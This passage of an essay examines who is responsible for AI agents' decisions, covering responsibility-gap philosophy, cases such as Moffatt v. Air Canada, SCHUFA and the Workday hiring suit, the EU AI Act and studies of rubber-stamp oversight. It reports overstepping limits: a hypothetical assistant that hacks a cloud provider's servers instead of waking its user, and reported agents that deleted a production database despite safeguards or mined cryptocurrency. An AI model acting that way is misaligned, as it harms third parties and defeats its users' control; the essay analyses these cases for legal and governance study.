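This division is sensible, but the two sides were never very far apart. The texts Wang uses for the provider's case are about releasing models, and a company can want strict controls on release without wanting to approve its customers' refunds. Wang works for a company, Ond Holdings, and promotes his own scheme for attaching approvals and evidence to each action, which he admits may bias him. He cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. That is good evidence of a mismatch between accountability and control, but it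 doesn't show which company should have the authority.

Ownership is hard to assign when the agent changes between its release and its action. Suppose the provider replaces the retailer's model with a newer version, which interprets the instruction to resolve complaints quickly as permission to pay late claims. The retailer changed nothing, and the provider had never seen the retailer's instructions. The retailer owns most of what followed if the provider announced the change, because it could have repeated its tests. Without notice, the retailer had no reason to test again, so the provider owns more. Even Jerry Caviston of Archive360, who holds the deployer accountable, told ITPro that a provider may share responsibility for a defect.

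### The argument for a responsibility gap

In all these cases the control exists and the problem is to locate it. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), made the harder claim that there may be no one to find. His argument about learning machines can be laid out in steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
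2. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a learning machine can, even in principle, predict what it will do.
3. So neither of them is responsible for what it does.
4. The machine can't be responsible either, and there is no other candidate.
5. So when a learning machine causes harm, there may be no one who is responsible for it.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap.

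Common sense largely supports the opening premise. We blame a driver who steers a working car into a wall, but not one whose brakes fail without warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents Matthias's claim as a matter of degree, in which people become less responsible as they become less able to control a technology or intervene in what it does. That version is more plausible than an all-or-nothing one, and it would mean that gaps in responsibility open gradually in companies.

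In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts philosophers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who think they exist but need not worry us much, and those who think we should worry.

One reply is that someone chose to use the machine. Johannes Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) argues that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon can be responsible for what it does, even though the commander doesn't select its targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's idea of tracing is similar. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink and then drive.

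The comparison is imperfect because drinking before driving is reckless, while deploying a well-tested AI agent may be reasonable. If two retailers use the same agent with the same care and only one suffers a loss, it seems odd to blame one more than the other, since they took the same risk. Deploying the agent makes both responsible for running that risk, but it is less clear that it makes the unlucky one more blameworthy because of the loss.

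In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argued that no gap exists because holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technologies as it has to other changes. Peter Königs was more cautious in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asking those who believe in gaps to say exactly when they occur and why they would be so bad. *Responsibility gaps and technology* suggests that much of this repeats an older dispute about how far responsibility depends on reactions such as resentment. A gap can easily open if being responsible means being a fair target of resentment, but if it means having to give reasons and put things right, a company can nearly always find someone to do so.

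### What an ordinary firm can foresee

For a firm like the retailer, the weak point is the claim that no one can predict what the machine will do, because people can predict kinds of action even when they can't predict single ones. If the AI agent gets 1% of 960 cases a day wrong, no one can predict which customers it will overpay. But if the errors are independent, the chance of a day without any is 0.99 to the power of 960, or about 1 in 15,000, so the service manager can be practically certain of errors every day. She can also guess what many of them will be, since paying a claim that the policy excludes is probably the most obvious mistake a refund agent can make.

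People can be responsible for harm without foreseeing the exact event. A restaurant that stores chicken badly is responsible when a diner falls ill, even though it couldn't know which diner it would be. If responsibility required that knowledge, employers couldn't be responsible for the effects of poor training, because they can't predict which member of staff will make a mistake or when.

The retailer can also limit the losses from behaviour it can't predict. If the agent handles 1,000 cases a day and can refund at most $200 on each, it can't pay out more than $200,000 a day. A finance director who accepts that ceiling knows the worst case for refunds without knowing how the agent works. No such figure exists for an agent that can email anyone or run any program. A company that grants such access knows that it doesn't know what might happen, so it has reason to be cautious, and its ignorance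 is a poor excuse if something goes wrong.

Matthias was also writing about machines that keep learning while in use. Many of today's AI agents run on a model that stays the same until the provider replaces it, and a deployer can retest the agent whenever the model or its instructions change. The agent will still receive complaints unlike any in the tests, but it changes less often than the machines he had in mind.

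So there is no responsibility gap for the $24,000 loss. There may even be too many responsible people, since any of the four departments could have prevented it.

### An action no one could foresee

It is hard to invent a case in which the refund agent does something no one could have foreseen. Overpaying, misreading the policy, revealing a customer's details and following a hidden instruction in a complaint are all familiar kinds of failure.

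A commenter on the European Commission's Futurium forum argued that when one AI agent creates another, the second belongs to no one, because a program brought it into existence. Valente (2026), in *The Interposition Problem*, replied that the first agent should have had no authority to create the second, and that the first person who authorised the task is responsible. This reply works if that person knew, or should have known, that the agent could create another, but not if nobody had any reason to suspect it.

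A better candidate is a harm that comes from many systems at once. Suppose thousands of shoppers use their own AI agents, which treat a burst of returns as a sign that a product is faulty. A few unrelated returns of one heater set off more, and within hours the retailer's agent has refunded thousands of heaters that work perfectly. The small company that makes them goes bankrupt. Every refund was within policy, every deployer had tested its own agent, and no one had seen all the systems together. One could still argue that this kind of event was foreseeable, because automated trading has made share prices collapse. If it wasn't, Matthias's premise about prediction holds here and nobody is to blame.

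Gaps like this also occur without AI. A kettle with a flaw no inspection could have found can burn someone without anyone being at fault, and people call that an accident. The heater case feels different because the harm came from thousands of things that look like decisions, and people expect a decision to have somebody behind it.

### Gaps that may be acceptable

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. People often face tragic choices, in which important values conflict and every option leaves something to regret. They can make such a choice and carry the burden, pretend that it isn't tragic, or delegate it. Delegating it to a machine reduces the burden rather than moving it to another person, because a machine feels none, but we get that benefit only if we accept that no one is fully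 responsible for the choice.

On a freezing night, a heating company might have five engineers and twenty households without heat. If an AI agent sets the order of visits, the dispatcher benefits because she doesn't have to go home thinking about the family she put last. But someone still had to decide whether the agent should put babies before the elderly, so part of the burden has moved to whoever wrote that rule. Their burden is probably lighter, because they chose calmly and without knowing which families would be affected.

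Danaher's argument is about tragic choices, which have no good answer, so it doesn't extend to ordinary mistakes like the late refunds, where there was a right answer and the agent got it wrong. A company that cited him to avoid explaining such an error would be misusing his argument. He is also concerned more with moral responsibility than with legal liability, as a review of his paper in Jotwell observes, so accepting a gap in blame doesn't rule out compensating the victims.

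### Having to answer without being to blame

Matthias's gap concerns blame, which is only one of the things people want when they ask who is responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) called it a *culpability gap* and distinguished it from gaps in moral accountability, in public accountability and in people's active sense of their own duties. A company can't make someone culpable by appointing them, because blame depends on what a person did and could have known. But it can assign a duty to answer for harm. The retailer can require the service manager to explain any harm her AI agent causes, put it right where possible and change the agent, even if she did nothing wrong. Similarly, the law sometimes imposes liability without fault.

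Assigning the duty in advance also carries a risk. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, and Elish notes that courts have upheld this even though the autopilot now controls most of the flight. The rule is useful because everyone on board knows who decides. But she thinks it also helps turn pilots into moral crumple zones, because they are still responsible for the aircraft after losing much of the control over it.

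A company can reduce this danger by basing the duty to explain on a person's job, and any penalty on how much control that person had. The service manager would then have to account for the whole $24,000, including the role of IT's missing date check, but she would lose pay only for the tests she could have run and didn't. The clerk who watched the screen would have to say what he saw but would not be penalised.

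## The view that the organisation answers, and what the law says

When the refund agent turns down a customer's valid $80 claim, she will ask the retailer for the money and won't care which department bypassed a form or wrote an instruction. Many lawyers and consultants think she is right to ask the retailer, because an organisation is responsible to outsiders for whatever its AI agents do, whoever inside it made the decision. Deloitte's *From AI autonomy to accountable action*, a guide for chief legal officers, takes this view: "The organization still owns the outcome."

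The best argument for holding the organisation responsible is that victims then don't have to prove which part of it was at fault. To prove that IT's shortcut led to the refusal, and not the service department's instruction, the customer would need the agent's instructions, the dates on which they changed and the log of her case. The retailer holds all of these, and nobody would pay a lawyer to get them in a dispute over $80.

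The retailer also gains a reason to decide which manager is responsible for the agent's decisions. Suppose wrong refusals cost its customers $50,000 a year, and better testing would halve that. A retailer that compensated every customer would gain from any testing that cost less than $25,000 a year, and would want a manager to see to it. But the incentive weakens if customers are less likely to claim. If they recover only a tenth of their losses, the retailer pays out $5,000 a year, and the same testing saves it only $2,500.

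### A chatbot on an airline's website

The best-known ruling is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and that same day Moffatt searched the airline's website for a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the chatbot also linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount within the week. The airline refused, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

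Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who heard the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". Later accounts, including The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is Rivers's reading of the airline's argument. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the website, and a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chat.

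Moffatt still had to prove the five parts of *negligent misrepresentation*. Rivers found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement, since customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another, and had lost money as a result. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

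He did not ask, or need to ask, who at Air Canada had written or tested the chatbot, which fits the view that the organisation answers. But he also found the airline careless, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have defended itself better. Air Canada, however, told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked and never produced the contract terms it relied on. Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, whereas an AI agent might have issued the refund itself. Moffatt also had to pursue the matter for fifteen months, which few customers would do for C$650, so the retailer's incentive to prevent such errors may be weak in practice.

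### No defence that the AI acted alone

California has written a similar idea into law. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Under the law, a defendant can't escape liability by pleading that its AI agent chose to act as it did. The claimant still has to prove the rest of her case, and the defendant may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. If the retailer's AI agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, for example, the retailer can still argue that the provider's faulty update was to blame, or that no reasonable company would have foreseen the leak.

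Defendants in California can therefore still use part of Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap by pleading that nobody could have predicted the harm, but they can't use the machine's independence as an excuse in itself.

### When a score is already the decision

Air Canada ran its own chatbot. Often, though, one company's software assesses a person and another company's employee acts on the assessment, so each company can claim that the other decided.

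The EU Court of Justice dealt with this in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A woman who had failed to get a loan asked it how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and said that its business partners made the actual decisions about contracts.

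Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. The Court had to rule on whether SCHUFA's credit score could be such a decision when a bank, not SCHUFA, then decided whether to lend.

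The Court held that the score is itself the decision when the party receiving it "draws strongly" on it in granting, refusing or ending a contract. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, and the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case when the score was low.

The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but would owe her no explanation because it had only prepared the decision. Lee and colleagues interviewed bank employees in a position similar to the bank's, who had to explain refusals they did not understand.

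Under the ruling, the score can be an automated decision even if a bank employee signs the loan refusal. She has formal authority, but the score determines the outcome if she nearly always follows it. The bank is still responsible for refusing the loan, and SCHUFA can't avoid its own duties by pointing to her signature.

The Court set no percentage for when a decision draws strongly on a score. A high refusal rate wouldn't prove that it does, because a careful employee might agree with the score nearly every time. The effect on the person must also be significant, so an outside company's fraud score that costs a customer an $80 refund might not qualify.

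### Whether the software company answers too

An American case about hiring raises the same problem under different law. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts how Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. Every application failed, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

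US anti-discrimination law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. "Agent" has its legal meaning here, so the alleged agent is Workday, the company, and the employers are its principals. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the claims of *disparate impact* proceed, in which a practice disadvantages one group, whether or not anyone intended it. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. She accepted that it could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated the job of rejecting and advancing applicants to it.

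Lin reasoned that the software, as the applicants described it, did more than apply the employers' own criteria. It was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some people and rejecting others. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and remove everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the employer has not handed over any part of the decision.

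Chang argues that Workday can be an employer's legal agent even though employers can't see how its software scores people. An agent normally acts under the principal's control, but Chang says the *right* to control is enough, even if the principal rarely uses it. Employers can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results or overrule them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, employers keep formal authority while Workday may hold much of the real authority, and on Chang's argument Workday can still be held accountable alongside them. Chang, who is defending the theory, acknowledges that some courts require closer control before they hold a principal liable for an agent as its employee.

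Chang extends the argument to software that only recommends. He argues that if recruiters are free to override a recommendation but almost never do, it carries as much weight as an automatic rejection. If they treat it as one consideration among several, the software company isn't their agent. This is close to the Court of Justice's test in SCHUFA, though Chang relies on agency law and the Court on privacy law.

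No court has yet decided whether Workday really was the employers' agent or whether its software discriminated. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a Workday spokesperson replied that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". The recent rulings and filings mainly concern which claims can go ahead, and whether applicants can sue together:

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
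| May 2025 | Lin provisionally allows a group claim for age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people later join |
| June 2026 | She lets most of the amended complaint proceed, including claims under California law by people who live elsewhere |
| September 2026 | The applicants ask her to certify wider classes for race, sex, age and disability |
| 10 November 2026 | Workday opposes those classes and asks her to break up the age group |
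| 9 March 2027 | Date set for the hearing |

According to the law firm Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the applicants argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether it disadvantages certain groups. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that each employer configures the software and makes its own decisions, so a court would have to examine job by job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. It also argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 applicants.

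Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak by itself because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Useful evidence would show whether the rate of rejection differed between the two groups of employers, and for which applicants.

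If Lin breaks up the age group, its members could still sue individually, as Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports, but hardly anyone would do so over one lost job application. Whether group claims are allowed therefore affects how much an organisation has to answer for in practice, since small harms to many people seldom reach a court any other way.

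### What the law requires inside the firm

Lawsuits come after the harm, but the EU AI Act also sets rules for how organisations must arrange supervision beforehand, at least for the AI systems it classes as high-risk.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act also asks that they be aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

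Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk. The clerk who watched the late refunds go out would not qualify as an overseer, having neither the purchase dates nor the authority to stop the refunds.

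These articles wouldn't protect him, though, because a refund agent is probably not high-risk. The high-risk category includes systems that select job applicants, help decide on promotions and dismissals, or assess people's creditworthiness. The duties are also not in force yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

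The Act requires the organisation to assign a competent overseer, and the organisation can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if it doesn't. The Act doesn't make the overseer personally accountable to a regulator, as the UK's senior managers regime can, or require the overseer to be the manager who chose the system or set its goals. A bank could comply by training a credit officer to override bad scores, without giving the executive who bought the scoring system any part in oversight.

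In September 2026 California passed a law on dismissals that AI alone decides. A worker who loses a job has an interest in being able to ask which manager decided it and why. How much such a law helps depends on what it requires the manager to do. If a signature were enough, a manager could approve forty names from an AI agent's list in two minutes without learning anything about the people on it.

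### An errand that ends in a break-in

It was easy to see which company had put the chatbot on Air Canada's website and what it had done wrong. Between March and May 2026, a working group of more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives in Singapore discussed a harder, hypothetical case. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports their discussions.

Alice uses a personal-assistant agent from a company, Y, and has told it to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. She asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs her details from a document on the servers of a cloud company, Z, but Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into the servers. The break-in prolongs the outage and exposes strangers' documents, and some of those strangers lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning,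 the agent recognised that breaking in was a high-impact action on which it would normally consult Alice, but noted that she was asleep and that the class might fill up.

Z and the strangers want compensation. They have no contract with Y, so they would probably have to sue for negligence, and each part of that claim is uncertain.

| What the victims must show | In their favour | Against them |
| --- | --- | --- |
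| Duty of care | Carelessness with such an agent could foreseeably hurt others | Y had no relationship with the strangers, and a duty to them might amount to a duty to everyone |
| Breach | Y could have tested whether the agent breaks rules to finish a task | Everyone involved may have taken reasonable care |
| Causation | The agent's reasoning shows that it set Alice's instruction aside | The model's training, Y's design and Alice's wording all shaped what it did |
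| Foreseeable type of harm | Financial loss is a familiar type of harm | Hacking is far removed from booking a class |

Foreseeability is particularly hard to apply. The law doesn't normally require anyone to foresee the exact *manner* of a harm, only its type. The group's example is a company that deploys a trading agent and never imagines that it might steal from other users' accounts. The company should still foresee that the agent could cause financial losses, so it may be liable for the theft. One could argue the same about Z's losses, but some members thought that a cyberattack by a booking assistant was too disproportionate an escalation to be foreseeable.

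Others suggested that because everyone knows AI agents behave unexpectedly, even their unexpected behaviour is foreseeable. But if such general knowledge made every harm foreseeable, foreseeability would no longer limit liability. It is more useful to ask which kinds of agent misconduct companies already know about. IMDA mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards and another that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. As such reports accumulate, companies will find it harder to call similar actions unforeseeable.

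Causation is also hard to prove in practice. The agent's written reasoning may not accurately record how the system arrived at its action, even though it looks like a confession. If it is accurate, it helps Alice, because an agent that sets one instruction aside might well have ignored a better one. To check its accuracy, victims would need training data, system logs and proprietary code that the companies hold.

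The case shows that the view that the organisation answers leaves much unsettled. If Alice's employer had deployed the agent, Z would have had an obvious company to sue, but would still have had to prove that the employer was careless. Under *strict liability*, Z would not have needed to prove this, because a defendant pays for the harm it causes even without fault. Some members favoured strict liability because victims would not have to argue over who in the chain did what. Others feared that companies would face open-ended claims, since harm from AI agents can spread widely.

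Another worry is *moral hazard*, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the cost. The chief technology officer of Singapore's government technology agency argues in the Business Times that companies would lose the incentive to test if careful and careless ones had to pay alike. This seems wrong for companies, because even if they all pay the same for each accident, a careful company should have fewer accidents. Testing that prevents $25,000 of compensation is worth $25,000 to the company whether or not liability depends on fault. The worry is better founded for users, because Alice has less reason to write careful instructions if Y pays for whatever goes wrong.

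The Singapore group discussed compromises, such as limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, capping the amount owed, or presuming fault unless the company disproves it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for damage from defective AI systems that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It is aimed mainly at makers and suppliers, so a company that merely uses an AI agent will usually fall outside it. Most of the Singapore group thought existing law could deal with many cases, but the group left open who should bear a loss that nobody could have foreseen.

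### Who pays and who should have decided

None of this law would have helped the finance director find out who had decided to spend $24,000 on late refunds. The customers were happy with their refunds and the retailer had harmed only itself, so nobody would sue it and no court would investigate.

A lawsuit can establish that an organisation must pay for an AI agent's decision without establishing which manager should have made, checked or stopped it. Air Canada would have owed Moffatt the same C$650.88 whether its marketing department, its IT staff or an outside contractor had failed to check the chatbot. An organisation can therefore pay such claims promptly for years without deciding which of its managers is responsible.

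Supporters of the view reply that firms can pass the consequences on internally through budgets, contracts and discipline. Most simply, the retailer could charge every payout to the department responsible, giving it a reason to prevent the next one. But the retailer would first have to choose that department, which comes close to naming an owner. If it instead split the cost equally among service, finance, IT and risk, each would have less incentive to prevent payouts. Testing that costs $10,000 and saves $25,000 is worthwhile for the retailer, but each department would save only $6,250, so none would pay for it alone.

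Contracts can pass the cost to other companies. Chang points out that Workday already negotiates *indemnities* (promises to cover another party's losses) with its customers, and he regards them as the proper way to divide the risk. But their terms depend on bargaining power, and IMDA's group expected stronger parties to disclaim most of the risk. A small retailer is unlikely to get a large AI provider to cover its refund errors. Even with a generous indemnity, the victim can still sue whichever company the law makes liable, and the retailer would still have to decide who should have noticed the errors.

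A company can discipline individual managers, but this works badly if it considers who was responsible only after something goes wrong. A manager can't repay a $500,000 settlement out of her salary. If the company never decided who owned the AI agent, it will be tempted to punish whoever was nearest, as in Elish's moral crumple zones. Deloitte advises companies to define before deployment who owns the process, which actions need approval and who can intervene. Liability gives companies a reason to do this, though Jeremy Korst's conversations with senior leaders suggest that many haven't yet. A company that waits for the settlement can still dismiss the manager nominally responsible for the AI agent, but if she had no power to change or stop it, her successor will have the same problem.

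## Is a person who approves or monitors still deciding?

The retailer's service manager approves every refund over $200, but she is really deciding only if she would refuse a bad proposal. If she would have noticed a forged receipt and refused the refund, she can fairly own the decisions she approves. If she would have clicked "approve" regardless, her approval made no difference, and whoever wrote the agent's instructions, designed her screen and set her daily workload has a better claim to own the decision.

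Supporters of a single named owner often rely on that person actually reviewing the decisions she approves, and people who tie ownership to control suspect that she often doesn't. A manager who only monitors sees a payment after the AI agent has made it, so she can't decide whether it goes ahead. She can still decide whether the agent carries on as it is, but only if she would notice a reason to stop it.

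### AI agents on the organisation chart

Some companies now present AI agents as staff whom a manager supervises. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

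According to Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, who worked on the study with Wiles, leaders treat AI as staff because they assume this will make the technology feel less foreign to workers or signal the company's ambitions to investors and customers. The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) reports that Wiles heard two HR executives say at a conference that the practice raised productivity and put their companies on the cutting edge.

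Fuller (2026) makes a better case in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, arguing that giving AI agents defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation, as companies do with employees, helps leaders decide which work to give to people and which to machines. But a company can do all of that without calling the agent an employee.

### The same documents under three labels

Wiles and colleagues then tested whether the label affects how well managers check work. Of the managers surveyed, 857 took part, and the analysis included the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets.

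The researchers randomly divided the managers into three groups. The first group heard that they had used an AI tool to produce the drafts. The second heard that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the third that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them. All managers in the same field reviewed the same documents.

Across the whole sample, calling the author an AI employee instead of a tool made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. It did seem to make a difference among managers whose companies already had AI agents on their organisation charts.

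| Managers with AI agents on their company's chart | Told that an AI tool wrote the drafts | Told that an AI employee wrote them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in finding errors, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another review when asking could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Share of accountability they gave themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Share they gave the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score combines the share of planted errors that a manager found with the share of flagged items that were errors. It fell by about 16%, while requests for another review rose by 44%. HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？* reports a 17% fall in a later version of the study, which has the new subtitle *Evidence on Delegation and Accountability*. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) and O’Donnell's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) both report that managers found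 18% fewer errors, but neither mentions that the effect appeared only in this subgroup.

Wiles offered an explanation in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet think of it as their own mistake, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe that Steve had made it. One manager told the researchers about an AI agent named Kevin. When something went wrong, people at the company asked why Kevin had made a mistake, according to Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*

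### How far to trust the subgroup

The subgroup is small. If 23% of the 813 managers had AI agents on their charts, only about 60 of those managers saw each label. On the figures in the March 2026 draft, which the researchers marked as preliminary, chance alone would produce an accuracy gap this large between the subgroup and everyone else about three times in a hundred, and accountability shifts this large six to eight times in a hundred. That is fairly weak evidence when a study measures many outcomes. The evidence for the rise in requests for review is stronger, since chance alone would produce a rise this large less than one time in a hundred.

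It also matters whether the researchers chose this subgroup before they saw the results. They asked about charts before the experiment, but the public part of the trial's registration (Bedard, 2026, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*) doesn't mention the subgroup, and the detailed analysis plan is not public.

The researchers assigned the labels at random, but companies chose whether to put AI agents on their charts. Those that did were larger, and their respondents were less senior. Wiles and colleagues found that none of company size, the technology industry or daily use of AI explained the pattern, but they report no similar check for seniority. The human label didn't reduce accuracy in the subgroup, so the effect doesn't seem to come from the word "employee" alone.

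The extra requests for review may not be as bad as they sound. The later version of the study calls this behaviour a "hot potato effect", and Wiles told HCAMag that managers were "kicking it down the road". But the experiment rewarded managers for asking for review when they had found fewer than half the errors, and penalised them for asking when they had found more. In the subgroup, the AI employee label made managers about 17 percentage points more likely to choose correctly whether to ask. They checked less well, but many seem to have known it. In a real company, the effect of these requests depends on whether the second reviewer reads the document or assumes that the first one did.

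Across the whole sample, managers who thought an AI tool had written the drafts found only about 41% of the planted errors, and those who thought a human had written them did no better. They had four minutes per document and would probably have found more with more time. Still, a signature from a manager who misses over half the errors is weak evidence that she decided anything, whether the company attributes the draft to an AI or a human.

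### Approval in everyday work

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission requests, and warned that people who see many such requests stop paying close attention. Many of the requests were presumably harmless, so the figure can't show how many approvals were careless.

The American health insurer Cigna is a clearer example of sign-off as a formality, although it used ordinary software and not an AI agent. According to ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the software flagged claims in which the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figures are right, the doctors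 can't have considered individual patients, and the refusals were the decisions of whoever designed the system and its list of diagnoses.

People may follow bad recommendations even when they read them. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,400 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, though the professionals' own biases still affected them.

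In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and showed a need for guidance on when to override the AI system. Discrimination was also difficult for them to see, because it appears in the pattern across many applicants, and a single recommendation to prefer one qualified candidate to another can look reasonable. The retailer's late refunds were similarly hard to spot because each was a plausible $80 payment.

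Workplace pressure also discourages disagreement. Some workers told Lee and colleagues that they had to explain why they overruled an AI system. Managers may also feel they have to make AI look successful. Enriquez (2026) interviewed 50 middle managers for *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* and describes some who wrote error-free drafts themselves, then pretended that an AI tool had written them. Someone under such pressure is unlikely to reject many of an AI agent's proposals.

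Some people keep the decision to themselves. In a ten-month trial that ITPro describes, 45 cybersecurity analysts put more than 3,000 questions to GPT-4, and they asked for an explicit recommendation in only 4% of them. The analysts mostly used it to interpret technical evidence and then judged the threat themselves. But they chose what to ask an assistant, whereas the service manager receives a finished proposal and would have to look at the claim before reading it to avoid being influenced.

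### What people lose when they only watch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge anticipated much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. If the machine works faster than the person or uses more information than they can take in, they can't follow each decision and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

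Bainbridge also argued that monitoring erodes the abilities it requires. People forget skills they don't use, and they need recent experience of a process to know quickly what is wrong with it. She cited vigilance research that found even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a screen on which little happens. Early automated plants worked partly because the people who watched them had once run them by hand, and she doubted that later generations would have the same skills.

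The retailer may find this out when its service manager leaves. She handled ordinary refunds for years before the AI agent took over, so she knows what a normal complaint looks like. A successor who has seen only exceptions and weekly totals would have less to compare them with.

Later studies mostly support Bainbridge, although none tests a manager who oversees an AI agent. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control held up fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. This is discouraging for managers, whose review is almost entirely mental work.

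*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics began using AI to spot growths that can become cancerous. The share of these examinations in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other causes could explain some of the fall, because the doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI and the patients or the workload may have changed. These doctors were still performing the examinations themselves, so someone who only monitors might lose more skill.

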